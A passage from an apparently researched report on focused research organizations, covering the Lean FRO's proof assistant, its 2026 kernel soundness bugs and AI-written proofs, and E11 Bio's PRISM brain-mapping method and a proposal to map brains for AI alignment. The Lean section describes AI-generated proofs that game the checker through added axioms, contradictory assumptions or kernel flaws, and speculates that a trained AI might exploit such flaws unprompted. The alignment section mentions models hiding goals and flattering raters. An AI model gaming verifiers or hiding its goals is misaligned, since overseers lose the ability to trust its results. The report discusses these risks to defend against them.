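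| grind automation | By July 2025 | Released in August 2025 |
| New compiler | By July 2025 if time allowed | Replaced the old one in 2025 |
| Stack allocation, a faster way for compiled programs to use memory | By July 2026 | Still at the design stage; coding to begin in 2027 |
| Standard library | Release candidate for version 1.0 by July 2026 | Older modules still only moving "close to stabilization" |
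| Code formatter | By July 2026 | Still to ship |

The Lean FRO delivered most of its main promises for the second year on time or a little late. The third year went less well. The most important delay is to the standard library, because other people's software depends on it. As late as December 2025, de Moura said the library was on track for the summer of 2026. He had also promised that 2026 would be the last year of significant changes to the language, which matters to anyone maintaining a million lines of Lean.

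Lean got faster in 2025, partly because of outside help. Six releases that year each reduced the number of processor instructions needed to build Mathlib by between 2.2 and 9.7 percent, for a compound reduction of about 21 percent. De Moura notes that 8.1 percentage points of the largest reduction came from Jovan Gerbscheid, an outside contributor. A company that kept its code private would not have received that help.

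Two automation tools show what a paid team can add. The first, grind, records the facts in a problem as if on a shared whiteboard, merges terms that turn out to be equal, and lets several specialized solvers add their conclusions until one of them finishes the proof. In an example on the Lean FRO's homepage, x and y are whole numbers, 11x + 13y lies between 27 and 45, and 7x − 9y is at least −10. It follows that 7x − 9y must be greater than 4, but only because x and y are whole numbers. The pair x = 1, y = 2 narrowly fails the second condition, with 7x − 9y equal to −11, while x = 2, y = 1 meets both conditions and gives 5. A person would have to rule out the values in between case by case, but grind does it with one word of Lean. By January 2026, Mathlib's contributors had used grind more than 2,800 times.

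The other tool, bv_decide, handles the fixed-width numbers that computer chips use. For example, it turns a question about two 64-bit numbers into a very large set of yes-or-no questions about individual bits and passes them to a fast outside program. Lean checks the certificate that the program returns with its answer, so users don't have to trust the program. De Moura reports that bv_decide solves 96 percent of a standard collection of such problems, compared with 99 percent for Bitwuzla, the best solver. bv_decide matters more for verifying software and hardware than for pure mathematics.

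In September 2026 the FRO replaced its yearly roadmaps with six-month ones because its field was "changing too quickly". Marblestone and Gamick recommend this sort of flexibility. The old roadmaps remain public and show that the formatter has been carried over from one to the next.

### Proofs by AI systems

When the FRO started, its users were people. Its second-year plans for AI included a chat assistant for Lean's editor, better search, and datasets for companies training models. By September 2026, AI systems had also become users. According to the latest roadmap, AI-generated proofs are becoming a major use of grind and bv_decide, so error messages have to work for AI agents as well as for people. The team has decided not to build a debugger, though users often request one, because AI agents are getting so good at finding bugs.

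The Lean FRO's timeline shows how quickly AI systems' use of Lean advanced. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used Lean to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. By January 2026, people working with AI systems were solving open research problems and supplying Lean proofs. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The following month, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

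A referee who spent one week on each of those manuscripts would need almost 14 years to read them all. AI companies have a strong reason to use Lean because it can check many of the arguments without waiting for a human reader. They also train models on Lean, since its kernel either accepts or rejects each attempted proof.

AI-written proofs need stricter checking, however. Rute (2025), writing on Lean's community forum, warns that many don't compile. Others add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Some look convincing only because of a quirk, such as contradictory assumptions placed just before the theorem. The FRO responded with a program called comparator. It takes a trusted copy of the statement and a submitted solution, runs each in isolation, and checks that the solution proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. By August 2026, Anthropic was calling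 comparator the standard validation tool when it announced a new result about the Riemann zeta function.

The FRO now runs three AI projects of its own:

- Tau Ceti is a library of mathematics written by AI agents. Mathematicians choose the targets, the agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every addition against published criteria.
- Hex is a set of programs for computer algebra. The FRO's staff write the specifications, then AI agents write both the programs and the proofs that they are correct. The FRO says the results are already competitive with the best unverified programs.
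- Palomar is a public registry of results proved in Lean. Each entry gives the exact statement, the libraries it depends on and the reviewers' comments, after Lean has checked the proof.

Palomar fits the FRO's purpose best. Every mathematician benefits from a reliable record of what people have proved, but nobody has much reason to pay for one alone. The case for Tau Ceti and Hex is weaker, since AI companies and universities can also produce mathematics and verified programs. Both projects do let the team test its own tools every day under the conditions its users now face. But the team hasn't finished its standard library, so it should be careful about starting more projects.

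### The false disproof of July 2026

In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted something false involving the Collatz conjecture. MIT Technology Review's *Are computers ready to solve this notoriously unwieldy math problem?* (2021) explains the conjecture. It concerns a process that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats. Starting from 5 gives 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and by 2021 computers had confirmed this for every number up to nearly 300 billion billion.

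On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" produced with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. Such a flaw could allow a proof of any statement. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the example to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes the official account, says the FRO pushed a fix within an hour. The corrected version came out the same day.

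This was a good response, and it depended on having paid staff who knew the kernel well. A volunteer project might have done as well with luck. The hour is counted from the formal report, and by then the false disproof had been public for three days. The FRO's own testing had not found the flaw.

The failure also showed that double-checking protects less well against deliberate deception than against accidental errors. In January, de Moura had argued that if several independent kernels accept a proof, one bug is very unlikely to affect them all. That is right for accidents. If each of two unrelated checkers wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, both would accept about one in a million. But someone trying to deceive the checkers can look for a weakness in each, so multiplying the probabilities no longer works. Kumar's file also got past nanoda, and Comparator didn't stop it either.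 The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda didn't share the kernel's flaw but had a different one, and the file exploited both.

AI systems make this kind of search easier. Six days before Gopinathan's report, the FRO had fixed another kernel flaw, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes this flaw as less dangerous because comparator caught it. An AI system trained to get proofs past the kernel might also learn to exploit such a flaw without being asked to. But Lean's maintainers can use the same systems to find the flaws first, and the FRO now plans to work with AI research teams that have access to the newest models.

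The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* discusses whether Lean's designers put too much into the kernel, and notes that people have found similar bugs in other proof assistants, including Isabelle. A smaller kernel would have fewer places for mistakes, but redesigning one that supports millions of lines of existing proofs would be slow and risky. The FRO has chosen to add more checkers. In its September roadmap, it promises simple commands that recheck a project with another kernel, or with every kernel shipped with Lean, so that independent checking becomes routine.

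It also released con-leche, a new checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction. That proof is written in Lean, so it isn't fully independent evidence, but it rules out many ordinary programming mistakes.

These measures had a public test on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, more than eight times the size of Mathlib a year earlier. Convergent Research's *Lean FRO* had set a target of handling million-line proofs.

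A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a statement that the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they checked it with Lean's official kernel, con-leche, a similar checker called con-ron, and outside tools in several programming languages. They ran the checks on an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in Alpöge's files could interfere.

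They also had to check that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Before he started, Loeffler and Stoll had added a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, as they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that the communities confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches Mathlib's definition exactly. Without that shared definition, the reviewers would have had to judge a statement supplied by the person claiming to have proved it.

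So the checkers that the FRO and its community had built gave mathematicians strong grounds for confidence within a day. menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* adds that a log kept by MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland showed some full rechecks still running on November 22.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Checking the Riemann proof didn't explain it. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge admitting that his Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has released a draft guide to the methods, but other mathematicians still have to work out which ideas matter and whether they apply elsewhere. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution but requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance by mathematicians.

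For software, the main danger is usually that a specification omits something. De Moura (2026, *Lean*) gives the example of zlib, a widely used compression program that an AI system converted to Lean. The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any input smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, returns the original. This is useful because losing data is the worst thing a compression program can do.

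But a program that left its input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, the program to be fast, or its output to work with other people's copies of zlib. It also doesn't cover how the decompressor handles a damaged or malicious file that the compressor never produced. The converted program passed ordinary tests that covered some of these points. An engineer could write further theorems, but would have to think of each requirement first.

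A proof also covers only the code it describes. Amazon uses Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove security properties of a model written in Lean, then test whether the model and the real program, which is written in another language, give the same results on many inputs. The proof covers every case for the model, but the evidence that the real program matches the model comes only from testing. Compilers, operating systems and chips can also introduce errors.

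Even the message that a proof has passed comes from code outside the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The security company had found a flaw in a basic text-handling function, which the FRO has since fixed. The kernel's reasoning was sound, so this was a different kind of failure from the one in July, but the result looked much the same to a user.

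Because of these limits, formal verification can't rule out every unintended permission given to an AI agent. Byron Cook, who leads automated reasoning at Amazon, told Computer Weekly that such permissions cause the scariest failures, and argued that formal verification eliminates this risk. It can prove that an agent will never access data outside a stated scope, which is valuable. But if the designers write the scope too broadly, the proof will hold and the agent will still have access they didn't intend. Large programs of verified software, which aim to apply such proofs to much more code, have the same problem.

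### After August 2028

The Lean FRO must support itself by August 2028, when it is due to become the Lean Foundation. Its roadmaps cite the Rust and Linux foundations as models. Such foundations usually collect yearly dues from the companies that rely on their software and give those companies some say in its direction.

Lean will still need work after 2028. New versions of operating systems will break old tools, AI systems will keep finding flaws, and mathematicians will want someone to maintain a registry such as Palomar. A more stable language might need fewer engineers, and AI agents may take over some of the maintenance. But the kernel, where mistakes matter most, will need people who understand it. If the foundation kept all 19 staff, it would need the same $6.7 million a year, which would take 22 gifts the size of Harmonic's every year.

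Five large AI companies could easily cover the Lean FRO's whole budget at about $1.3 million each, but each would prefer the other four to pay. The FRO's timeline lists gifts from Amazon and Harmonic but none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose models produced many of the proofs the FRO celebrates.

Some of these companies do fund related work. Anthropic donated $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which maintains free software used across the internet. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each committed $5 million to a program run by the Simons Foundation, with some of Anthropic's share in computing and access to its models. NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026) says the program will support workshops and similar efforts to help mathematicians understand AI-assisted results. Such workshops are worthwhile, but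 they don't fund repairs to Lean's kernel.

The companies have a better reason than goodwill to contribute, because independent checking makes their results more credible. When Anthropic's mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people believed it sooner because a nonprofit outside the company had checked it with tools that anyone could run. A check using a private version of Lean, maintained inside Anthropic, would have been much less convincing. Cook gives a similar reason for keeping Lean outside Amazon, saying that customers and regulators can inspect the tools.

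This also creates a conflict of interest. A foundation that depends on AI companies would be certifying results announced by its donors, and a slow or skeptical verdict could annoy one of them. Amazon's position already deserves attention because it is the largest single donor and employs the chief architect. Having many donors would help, and so would the independent checkers, because a university with enough computing power could repeat the test and publish a different answer.

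I would expect Lean itself to survive 2028, since too many organizations now depend on it.

The dull work is less certain to continue at its present standard, because companies can more easily justify paying for features they need than for error messages that help students.

### The five questions

The Lean FRO has a named product, the Lean proof assistant, and its roadmaps divide the work into parts that outsiders can check. The three AI projects have made the product's boundaries less clear, and Tau Ceti in particular is closer to using Lean than to building it.

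Most of the work on Lean needs one engineering team, because the kernel, elaborator, compiler and editor depend on one another. The first roadmap warns newcomers away from the most delicate parts. But Mathlib has grown well with hundreds of contributors, and outsiders have made some of the best improvements to Lean itself. The full-time team is most valuable for the central code and for emergencies such as the one in July 2026.

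*Would investors and universities leave it undone?* In 2023 they probably would have left much of it undone. The FRO can claim credit for making Lean and Mathlib faster and easier to use, but both already existed. AI companies were taking an interest by then, and Amazon or Google might eventually have hired a team, but that team would have served its employer first. Investors now fund startups that use Lean, which shows demand for it but doesn't pay for its upkeep.

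*Can the team finish in about three to seven years?* It can finish particular components, and has finished several, but maintaining a proof assistant is ongoing work. The five-year term gives the team secure funding while it improves Lean and finds permanent supporters.

*Will someone use it and keep it afterwards?* Lean already has users, with more than 90,000 unique installations of its main editor extension between the start of 2024 and January 2026. AI systems also now add far more proofs than people could write. The planned foundation still needs enough regular income to employ the people who keep the kernel sound.

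## E11 Bio: cheaper brain maps, and the claim that they would help alignment

E11 Bio, an FRO in Alameda, California, led by Andrew Payne, is developing a cheaper way to do connectomics, the mapping of the connections between neurons. It had to invent its product, whereas the Lean FRO took over software that people already used. In September 2025 E11 published results from a tiny piece of mouse brain. A month earlier, Payne and Marblestone had proposed a second FRO that would map five whole brains. They argue that the maps would help researchers give AI systems safer motivations. E11 can measure its progress toward cheaper maps, but the argument about AI depends on several further steps, most of which nobody has tried.

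### Why tracing neurons costs so much

A neuron has many branches, some thinner than a thousandth of a millimeter, densely tangled with those of other cells. Neurons pass signals to one another at contacts called synapses. To draw a complete wiring diagram, or connectome, researchers have to follow every branch and record which two neurons meet at each synapse.

In the standard method, technicians cut brain tissue into ultra-thin sections, photograph each one with an electron microscope, and align the photographs into a three-dimensional image. Software then traces the neurons from section to section. It makes split errors, which break one neuron into pieces, and merge errors, which join parts of different neurons. People have to find and correct both, a step neuroscientists call proofreading.

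This takes an enormous amount of work. The preprint that describes E11's method, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), cites a recent map of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain. Its makers needed more than a million corrections to release about 1,500 proofread neurons, or nearly 700 per neuron. They had also lost some sections, so they divided the volume and reconstructed the parts separately. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) adds that nobody has yet traced neurons through sliced tissue measuring even one millimeter in all three dimensions. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimeters.

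*A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts cost estimates from a report by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost about $300 million for imaging and $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them automatically. Proofreading would cost $2 billion a year for 7 to 15 years. That implies $14 billion to $30 billion for proofreading, although the same chart gives a total of $7 billion to $21 billion. Even $7 billion is more than six times the other two costs combined. Payne puts proofreading at over 95 percent of the total cost, so a faster microscope alone would barely reduce it.

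### How PRISM works

E11 calls its method PRISM, for Protein-barcode Reconstruction via Iterative Staining with Molecular annotations. Payne and colleagues compare ordinary tracing to reading a black-and-white subway map, where it is hard to tell which line is which after two cross. Color makes the lines easy to tell apart, and PRISM gives neurons the equivalent of colors in four stages.

**Labeling.** The team made 18 versions of a fluorescent protein that spreads throughout a cell, each with a different tag, and calls each version a "protein bit". They put the genes for these proteins into viruses and injected the mixture into a mouse's brain. The viruses infect neurons at random, so one neuron might make bits 2, 7 and 11 while its neighbor makes 7 and 15. Each combination is a barcode, and since each of the 18 bits can be present or absent, there are 2<sup>18</sup> − 1, or 262,143, possible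 barcodes. Ordinary fluorescent colors allow about 128 combinations. Other laboratories have made more varied barcodes out of RNA, but RNA doesn't fill the cell, so researchers can't use it to trace thin branches.

**Expansion.** The team soaks slices of brain in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue fivefold in every direction. Two structures 60 nanometers (millionths of a millimeter) apart end up 300 nanometers apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Such microscopes are much cheaper than electron microscopes, and many laboratories already have them.

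A light microscope can distinguish only a few colors at once, so the team stains the tissue with antibodies that stick to a few of the bits, photographs it, washes the antibodies off with a hot detergent solution, and repeats the process for the next few. They stain one bit repeatedly so that software can line up the images from different rounds.

To trace neurons, the software estimates whether each pair of nearby points in the image belongs to the same neuron. It makes one estimate from shape and another from the barcodes, then multiplies them. For example, two touching branches might score 0.9 on shape but only 0.1 on barcodes, because their barcodes differ. The product is 0.09, so the software keeps the branches separate.

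Multiplying makes the software less likely to join pieces, so it leaves many neurons in fragments. The designers chose this because a fragment of a single neuron still has a clean barcode, while two wrongly fused neurons have a mixture that is hard to separate. The software then averages the barcode over each fragment, looks for other fragments within about 10 microns (thousandths of a millimeter), and joins those that match. E11 calls this step automatic proofreading.

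Parts of this plan predate E11. *Feasibility of 3D Reconstruction of Neural Morphology Using Expansion Microscopy* (2017) examined whether barcodes could guide tracing in expanded tissue. E11's contribution was to make the proteins, antibodies, gel, microscopy and software work together on a real brain.

### The mouse-hippocampus pilot

Park and colleagues tested PRISM in a year-old mouse's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They imaged about 10 million cubic microns, the volume of a cube roughly a fifth of a millimeter on each side. In 12 rounds of imaging, they detected all 18 bits and five proteins found at synapses.

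Of the 298 cell bodies in the volume, 146 (49 percent) had at least one bit. These labeled cells averaged four bits, and about 80 percent of them had a unique barcode. Most of the rest had only one bit.

E11 describes PRISM as adding 100,000 colors to the subway map. That number comes from a simulation in which a million labeled cells had about 100,000 different barcodes, so ten cells shared each barcode on average. In the same simulation, half the cells would have a unique barcode only if the experiment labeled no more than about 5,000 cells. That limit would rise to about 160,000 cells with ideal viruses and evenly balanced bits. But the software compares only nearby fragments when it joins them, so two neurons at opposite ends of the brain can safely share a barcode.

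The team checked the software's work against 1,542 paths that people had traced by hand, and compared it with similar software that used a single-channel gray image of the same tissue. With barcodes, the software followed a branch for 18 percent of the longest possible distance before making an error, up from 4.6 percent without them. The number of corrections needed fell from 1,466 to 690. These results are from before the automatic proofreading step.

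The team tested that step in a smaller region, where the distance rose from 44.6 to 61 percent. Split errors fell by 60 percent on the team's measure, but merge errors almost tripled from a low starting point. Merge errors could do more harm to a wiring diagram than split errors, because fusing two neurons could assign thousands of connections to the wrong cell. Six hand-checked neurons had an average of 2,028 synapses each.

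E11's headline claim is an eightfold improvement in the distance traced without error. The two gains in the preprint's main text, about 3.9-fold and 1.4-fold, multiply to only about 5.4, so the eightfold figure presumably comes from a different region or a different version of the measure. The team chose the smaller region partly because it had obvious breaks to repair, so the gain elsewhere may be lower.

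The pilot has other limits:

- The baseline shows what barcodes add to light-microscope images of labeled neurons. It doesn't show that PRISM traces more accurately than the best software working on electron-microscope images.
- About half the cells had no label, so the result is a map of some neurons and can't be a complete wiring diagram.
- The hand-traced paths followed the main branches and left out small spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit.
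- Accuracy fell substantially outside the region the team chose for scoring, where the separate image stacks fitted together less well.

According to the preprint, PRISM can also reconnect neurons across gaps of hundreds of microns, so a lost section would no longer cut a map in two. However, the team only simulated these gaps. They divided the volume into blocks, assumed perfect tracing inside each block, and checked whether the barcodes could match the pieces. A reviewer on Sciety, a site that collects comments on preprints, couldn't find any real reconnections over such distances, and also noticed that accuracy improved steeply between three and six bits but seemed to level off between 12 and 18.

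PRISM has already produced research results. The software detected about 9 million synapses in the volume, at a density that agrees with earlier estimates from electron microscopes. The team also found that unusually large clusters of synapses tend to have neighbors of similar size on the same branch. A small laboratory could use the method for this kind of study without mapping a whole brain.

### From a speck to a whole mouse

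The pilot covered about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. The table compares it with what a complete map would require.

| Measure | 2025 pilot | Whole mouse brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 0.01 cubic millimeters | About 500 cubic millimeters |
| Cells with a barcode | 49 percent | Nearly all, or a second stain that shows the rest |
| Possible barcodes | 262,143 | About a billion, if E11 reaches 30 bits |
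| Joining separate slices | Simulated gaps only | Thousands of slices |
| Human corrections | Roughly halved before automatic proofreading | Reduced more than a hundredfold |

The last row follows from E11's goal of cutting the cost a hundredfold. An electron-microscope map would cost about $22.1 billion, using the upper estimate of $21 billion for proofreading, and a hundredth of that is $221 million. Even if proofreading were free, the remaining $1.1 billion would be about five times that target.

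So the other costs have to fall too. Payne expects light microscopes to cut the cost of imaging tenfold and better software to cut the cost of automatic tracing by a factor of 10 to 100. If he is right, those two steps would cost $38 million to $110 million. That would leave $111 million to $183 million for proofreading, which would have to become 115 to 190 times cheaper. Halving the number of corrections is a good first result, but it falls far short of that reduction.

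Storage is another obstacle. Payne estimates that keeping the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, several times the target for the whole project. He proposes compressing and processing the images as they come off the microscope. This should work in principle, but if scientists later write better tracing software, they might have no raw images to run it on.

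E11's roadmap is to increase both volume and barcode diversity about tenfold each year and to reach a whole mouse brain by the end of 2029. The dates are consistent with that rate, at which 50,000-fold growth takes 4.7 years. E11 should be working with volumes of about one cubic millimeter by the end of 2026, which gives outsiders an easy way to check its progress. As of late May 2026, the newest post on E11 Bio's blog was from October 2025, when it released the pilot data, so the blog doesn't show whether the organization is on schedule.

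Other groups are also trying to reduce these costs. LICONN, a method Tavakoli and colleagues published in 2025, stains proteins throughout expanded tissue so that a light microscope can show every cell, including those with no barcode. E11 wants to combine it with PRISM to fill in the half of the picture that PRISM leaves unlabeled. Google researcher Michał Januszewski and his co-authors have developed PATHFINDER, software that makes better use of a neuron's overall shape. Payne and colleagues describe such software as a useful complement to barcodes.

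Tracing software could also compete with barcodes. If it learns to trace neurons in gray images with very few errors, barcodes will save less proofreading but still require many extra rounds of staining. They would then be most useful for reconnecting neurons across gaps, which E11 has tested least. A good next demonstration would be to remove a real slice, trace the neurons on both sides, and count how many the software reconnects correctly.

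### The proposal to map brains for alignment

In *Mapping the brain for alignment*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in August 2025, Marblestone and Payne propose that Congress fund a Comparative Brain Connectome Initiative, an FRO under NSF, at $30 million a year for five years. Both have expertise, but they also have an interest in the plan, because they would be natural candidates to advise the initiative and E11 would gain the largest customer for its technology.

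The initiative would map five brains from animals with different social instincts. Two would come from laboratory mice, one male and one female. The other three would come from a prairie vole, which forms a lasting bond with its mate; a tree shrew, which is highly territorial and closer to primates; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in unusually cooperative colonies.

The circuits that matter most for the argument are deep in the brain, below the cortex. Researchers have mapped cubic millimeters of cortex, but these maps leave out the structures that generate rewards and drive bonding, parenting and play. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* explains the underlying theory, which draws on the work of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and divides the brain into two parts. One part learns from experience, much like an artificial neural network during training. The other is mostly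 hardwired and determines what the first finds rewarding or unpleasant.

On this theory, an animal's cooperative behavior depends heavily on the hardwired part. AI developers face a similar design problem when they choose reward signals, the scores a model learns to increase during training. According to the proposal, people's ratings of a model's answers provide a single, fairly crude signal, while a mammal's brain has several competing signals. The proposal warns that training on ratings may shape a model's outward behavior without changing its hidden goals, much as a sociopath can learn to seem kind.

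The five-year timetable is ambitious. In the first year, the organization would install its microscopes and release an image of 10 cubic millimeters of brain, a thousand times the volume of the pilot. By the end of the second, it would deliver a complete map of the male mouse brain, with the major cell types and neurotransmitters marked. It would label reward circuits in the third year. In the fourth, it would map three more species and invite alignment researchers to search the maps for useful circuits. In the fifth, it would finish the datasets and open the facility to outside users.

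About $50 million would pay for equipment and $100 million for everything else. That averages $30 million per brain, including equipment. The total is about four and a half times what Convergent's typical FRO has cost.

### Could the maps arrive on time and on budget?

After equipment, the plan has $20 million per brain for staff, chemicals, computing and corrections. Even if all of that went to proofreading, it would be only 1/350 of the lowest electron-microscope estimate, so the plan depends on software doing almost all the checking. IFP writes both that the technology is ready for a new FRO to apply and that a map might cost about $30 million "in the near future". Eight months earlier, Payne had written in a roadmap that much work remained before PRISM could handle large volumes, and the pilot supports that more cautious description.

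Each additional species also needs its own preparation. Park and colleagues tested PRISM in mice, and the viruses that carry the barcodes would also have to work in voles, tree shrews and mole-rats. A tree shrew's brain is several times the size of a mouse's, so at least that map would cost much more than the $30 million average.

If the organization received its money at the start of 2027 and met every milestone, it would finish mapping the first mouse at the end of 2028 and the other species in 2030. Alignment researchers would then have to interpret the maps, turn what they learned into a training method, and persuade developers to use it. Marblestone and Payne argue that there is still time for new approaches, but they also expect AI agents to take on long and complex tasks within a few years. The sooner such agents arrive, the less the maps can influence the first generation. The maps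 might still help with later systems, or if AI progress slows.

The organization could shorten this delay by mapping the hypothalamus and the other deep reward structures first. A partial map would miss many long-distance connections, but it would let researchers test the alignment argument before anyone paid to map five complete brains.

### From wiring to a reward signal

A connectome shows which neurons can communicate, but it doesn't directly show what signals they send, how strongly one affects another at a given moment, or how hormones change the whole circuit when an animal is hungry or caring for its young. Researchers have to learn much of this from recordings and experiments on living animals.

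Marblestone and Payne's plan addresses part of the problem by marking cell types and neurotransmitters on the map. PRISM is well suited to this because the staining process that reads barcodes can also detect other proteins. Payne's roadmap also cites 2024 research in which models built on the fly's wiring diagram predicted neural activity across its visual system. This is good evidence that scientists can learn a lot about function from wiring. But vision is a favorable case, since scientists know roughly what the circuit is for and can control exactly what the fly sees. They know much less about what a vole's bonding circuit computes. Meridial, a British FRO that aims to image synapses in living animals, may eventually provide some of the missing information.

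Many steps would remain after mapping. Suppose the vole's map shows a strong connection, absent in the mouse, between neurons that recognize a familiar animal and neurons that produce reward. Researchers might guess that this connection makes a vole enjoy being near its mate. They would then have to test this by blocking the connection in living voles, and check that other voles have it too. With only one brain mapped for each species except the mouse, the maps can't separate differences between species from differences between individuals.

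If the guess turned out to be right, a developer would have to decide what corresponds to a mate for an AI system. Rewarding a model for the company and approval of a familiar user might produce something like loyalty, but it might also produce more of the flattery that human ratings already encourage. The circuit works in voles because their surroundings, bodies and other drives keep it in check.

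### How much does it matter that AI isn't built like a brain?

Current language models learn mostly by predicting text, and only later from rewards. They have no bodies to keep warm or young to feed. They also adjust their connections differently from brains, so copying a brain circuit neuron by neuron into a language model would make little sense.

Marblestone has a reasonable answer to this. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* sums up his view: the brain's secret is its reward functions, not its architecture. If so, two learners could be built very differently and still benefit from similar rewards. Researchers would take a principle from the maps, such as how a crude inborn signal becomes attached to a complicated idea that the animal learns later.

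A mammal comes to care about particular individuals, even though its genes can't contain descriptions of them. AI developers would similarly like to specify a simple goal in advance and have it apply correctly to concepts a model forms during training. If researchers could learn from a connectome how mammals do this, it could help alignment even though brains and artificial neural networks differ.

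Researchers can already test some of the simpler principles without a map. For example, they can train a model on several competing rewards and see whether it behaves better than a model trained on one. If it does, the map might suggest better combinations of rewards, but if it doesn't, the details of a mouse's reward system become less promising as a guide. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, lists other open questions that bear on AI safety, including how people balance competing rewards and how they imagine what others are thinking. Comparing reward circuits suits the first question better than the second, which probably depends heavily on the learning part of the brain.

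Even a perfect copy of mammalian motivation might not give developers what they want. The proposal calls mammals only "(mostly) cooperative". Prairie voles protect their mates but attack strangers, and naked mole-rats cooperate within a colony but can be hostile to outsiders. Humans have elaborate social instincts and still commit fraud and start wars. Evolution favored drives that helped animals leave descendants, not drives that made them carry out someone else's intentions. An AI system with strong drives of its own could be harder to direct than one without them.

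Alignment researchers could still learn from the maps where these drives fail or conflict. That would be basic research, though, and nobody can promise that it would produce a working reward system within five years.

### The five questions, asked twice

The questions of fit give different answers for the mapping tool and for the alignment aim.

| Question | Mapping tool | Alignment aim |
|---|---|---|
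| Is there a named product? | Yes: PRISM's proteins, protocols, software and data | Five brain maps are a product, but "safer motivation" isn't |
| Does it need one engineering team? | Yes, for the combined system | For the maps, but not for interpreting them |
| Would investors and universities leave it undone? | Partly | Probably, at this scale |
| Can the team finish in three to seven years? | A usable tool, yes; the hundredfold saving is uncertain | The maps might be finished, but the reward design has no clear end |
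| Will someone use it and keep it afterwards? | Neuroscientists can use it now | No AI developer has a stated role as a user |

The tool is a good fit for an FRO because its parts depend on one another, and a single team can change one part to suit another. A protein bit is useful only if the antibody can still bind to it after the gel has expanded and the team has washed the tissue several times, and the software depends on the quality of all those steps. E11 did this work with help from the Francis Crick Institute in London, where Sung Yun Park led the imaging of the pilot, and from laboratories at MIT and the Max Planck Society.

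It is less clear what would have happened without E11. Universities, charities and Google were already improving brain mapping, and some of their methods may reach the same price. Still, a university laboratory would have had little reason to spend years testing antibodies and preparing the results for others to use. Marblestone and Payne also argue that drug companies don't focus on mapping circuits and couldn't capture most of the benefit. That seems right for complete, open maps, but it applies less to the labeling method, which E11 has applied to patent and hopes to use in developing therapies.

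E11 has started to deal with the upkeep of its tools. Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes DNA to laboratories, supplies the barcode genes, and Amazon hosts the data in a public collection. According to E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology*, the genes are available only to noncommercial users, so a drug company would need a separate agreement. The data and E11's image-processing library can be used commercially. With these arrangements, researchers could keep using the existing version if E11 closed, but somebody would still have to improve the method and help new users.

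The weak points in the case for alignment concern what happens after the maps exist. Interpreting them is open-ended science, which suits Kalil's approach of funding many people in many laboratories better than it suits one team with a deadline. The maps might also help researchers study autism, schizophrenia and depression, which Marblestone and Payne describe as disorders of wiring. A donor who would pay $150 million for the benefits to neuroscience and medicine could reasonably count any help with alignment as a bonus, but one who cares only about alignment should want more evidence first.

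Researchers could gather that evidence before they have a map of a mouse brain. Neuroscientists already have a complete map of the fruit fly's brain, including circuits through which the fly learns from reward and punishment. A small team could spend a year or two trying to derive a reward rule from those circuits and testing whether it makes a simple AI agent behave more reliably than rules that researchers invented without the map. This would be the kind of "seedling" that Gamick recommends. The experiment would teach researchers little about friendship, but it would test whether they can derive a useful reward signal from a wiring diagram at all.

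## Other FROs: what they delivered and how they end

Convergent has launched about a dozen FROs, so the Lean FRO and E11 Bio aren't enough to judge whether FROs work in general. Four others have released tools or data in proteomics, pharmacology, ocean science and microbiology. A fifth, Forest Neurotech, is the clearest case so far of an FRO whose technology attracted investors. Three years after its launch, all three of its founders had moved to companies that use ultrasound to read the brain, and the nonprofit had a new name and chief executive.

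### Four tools and datasets

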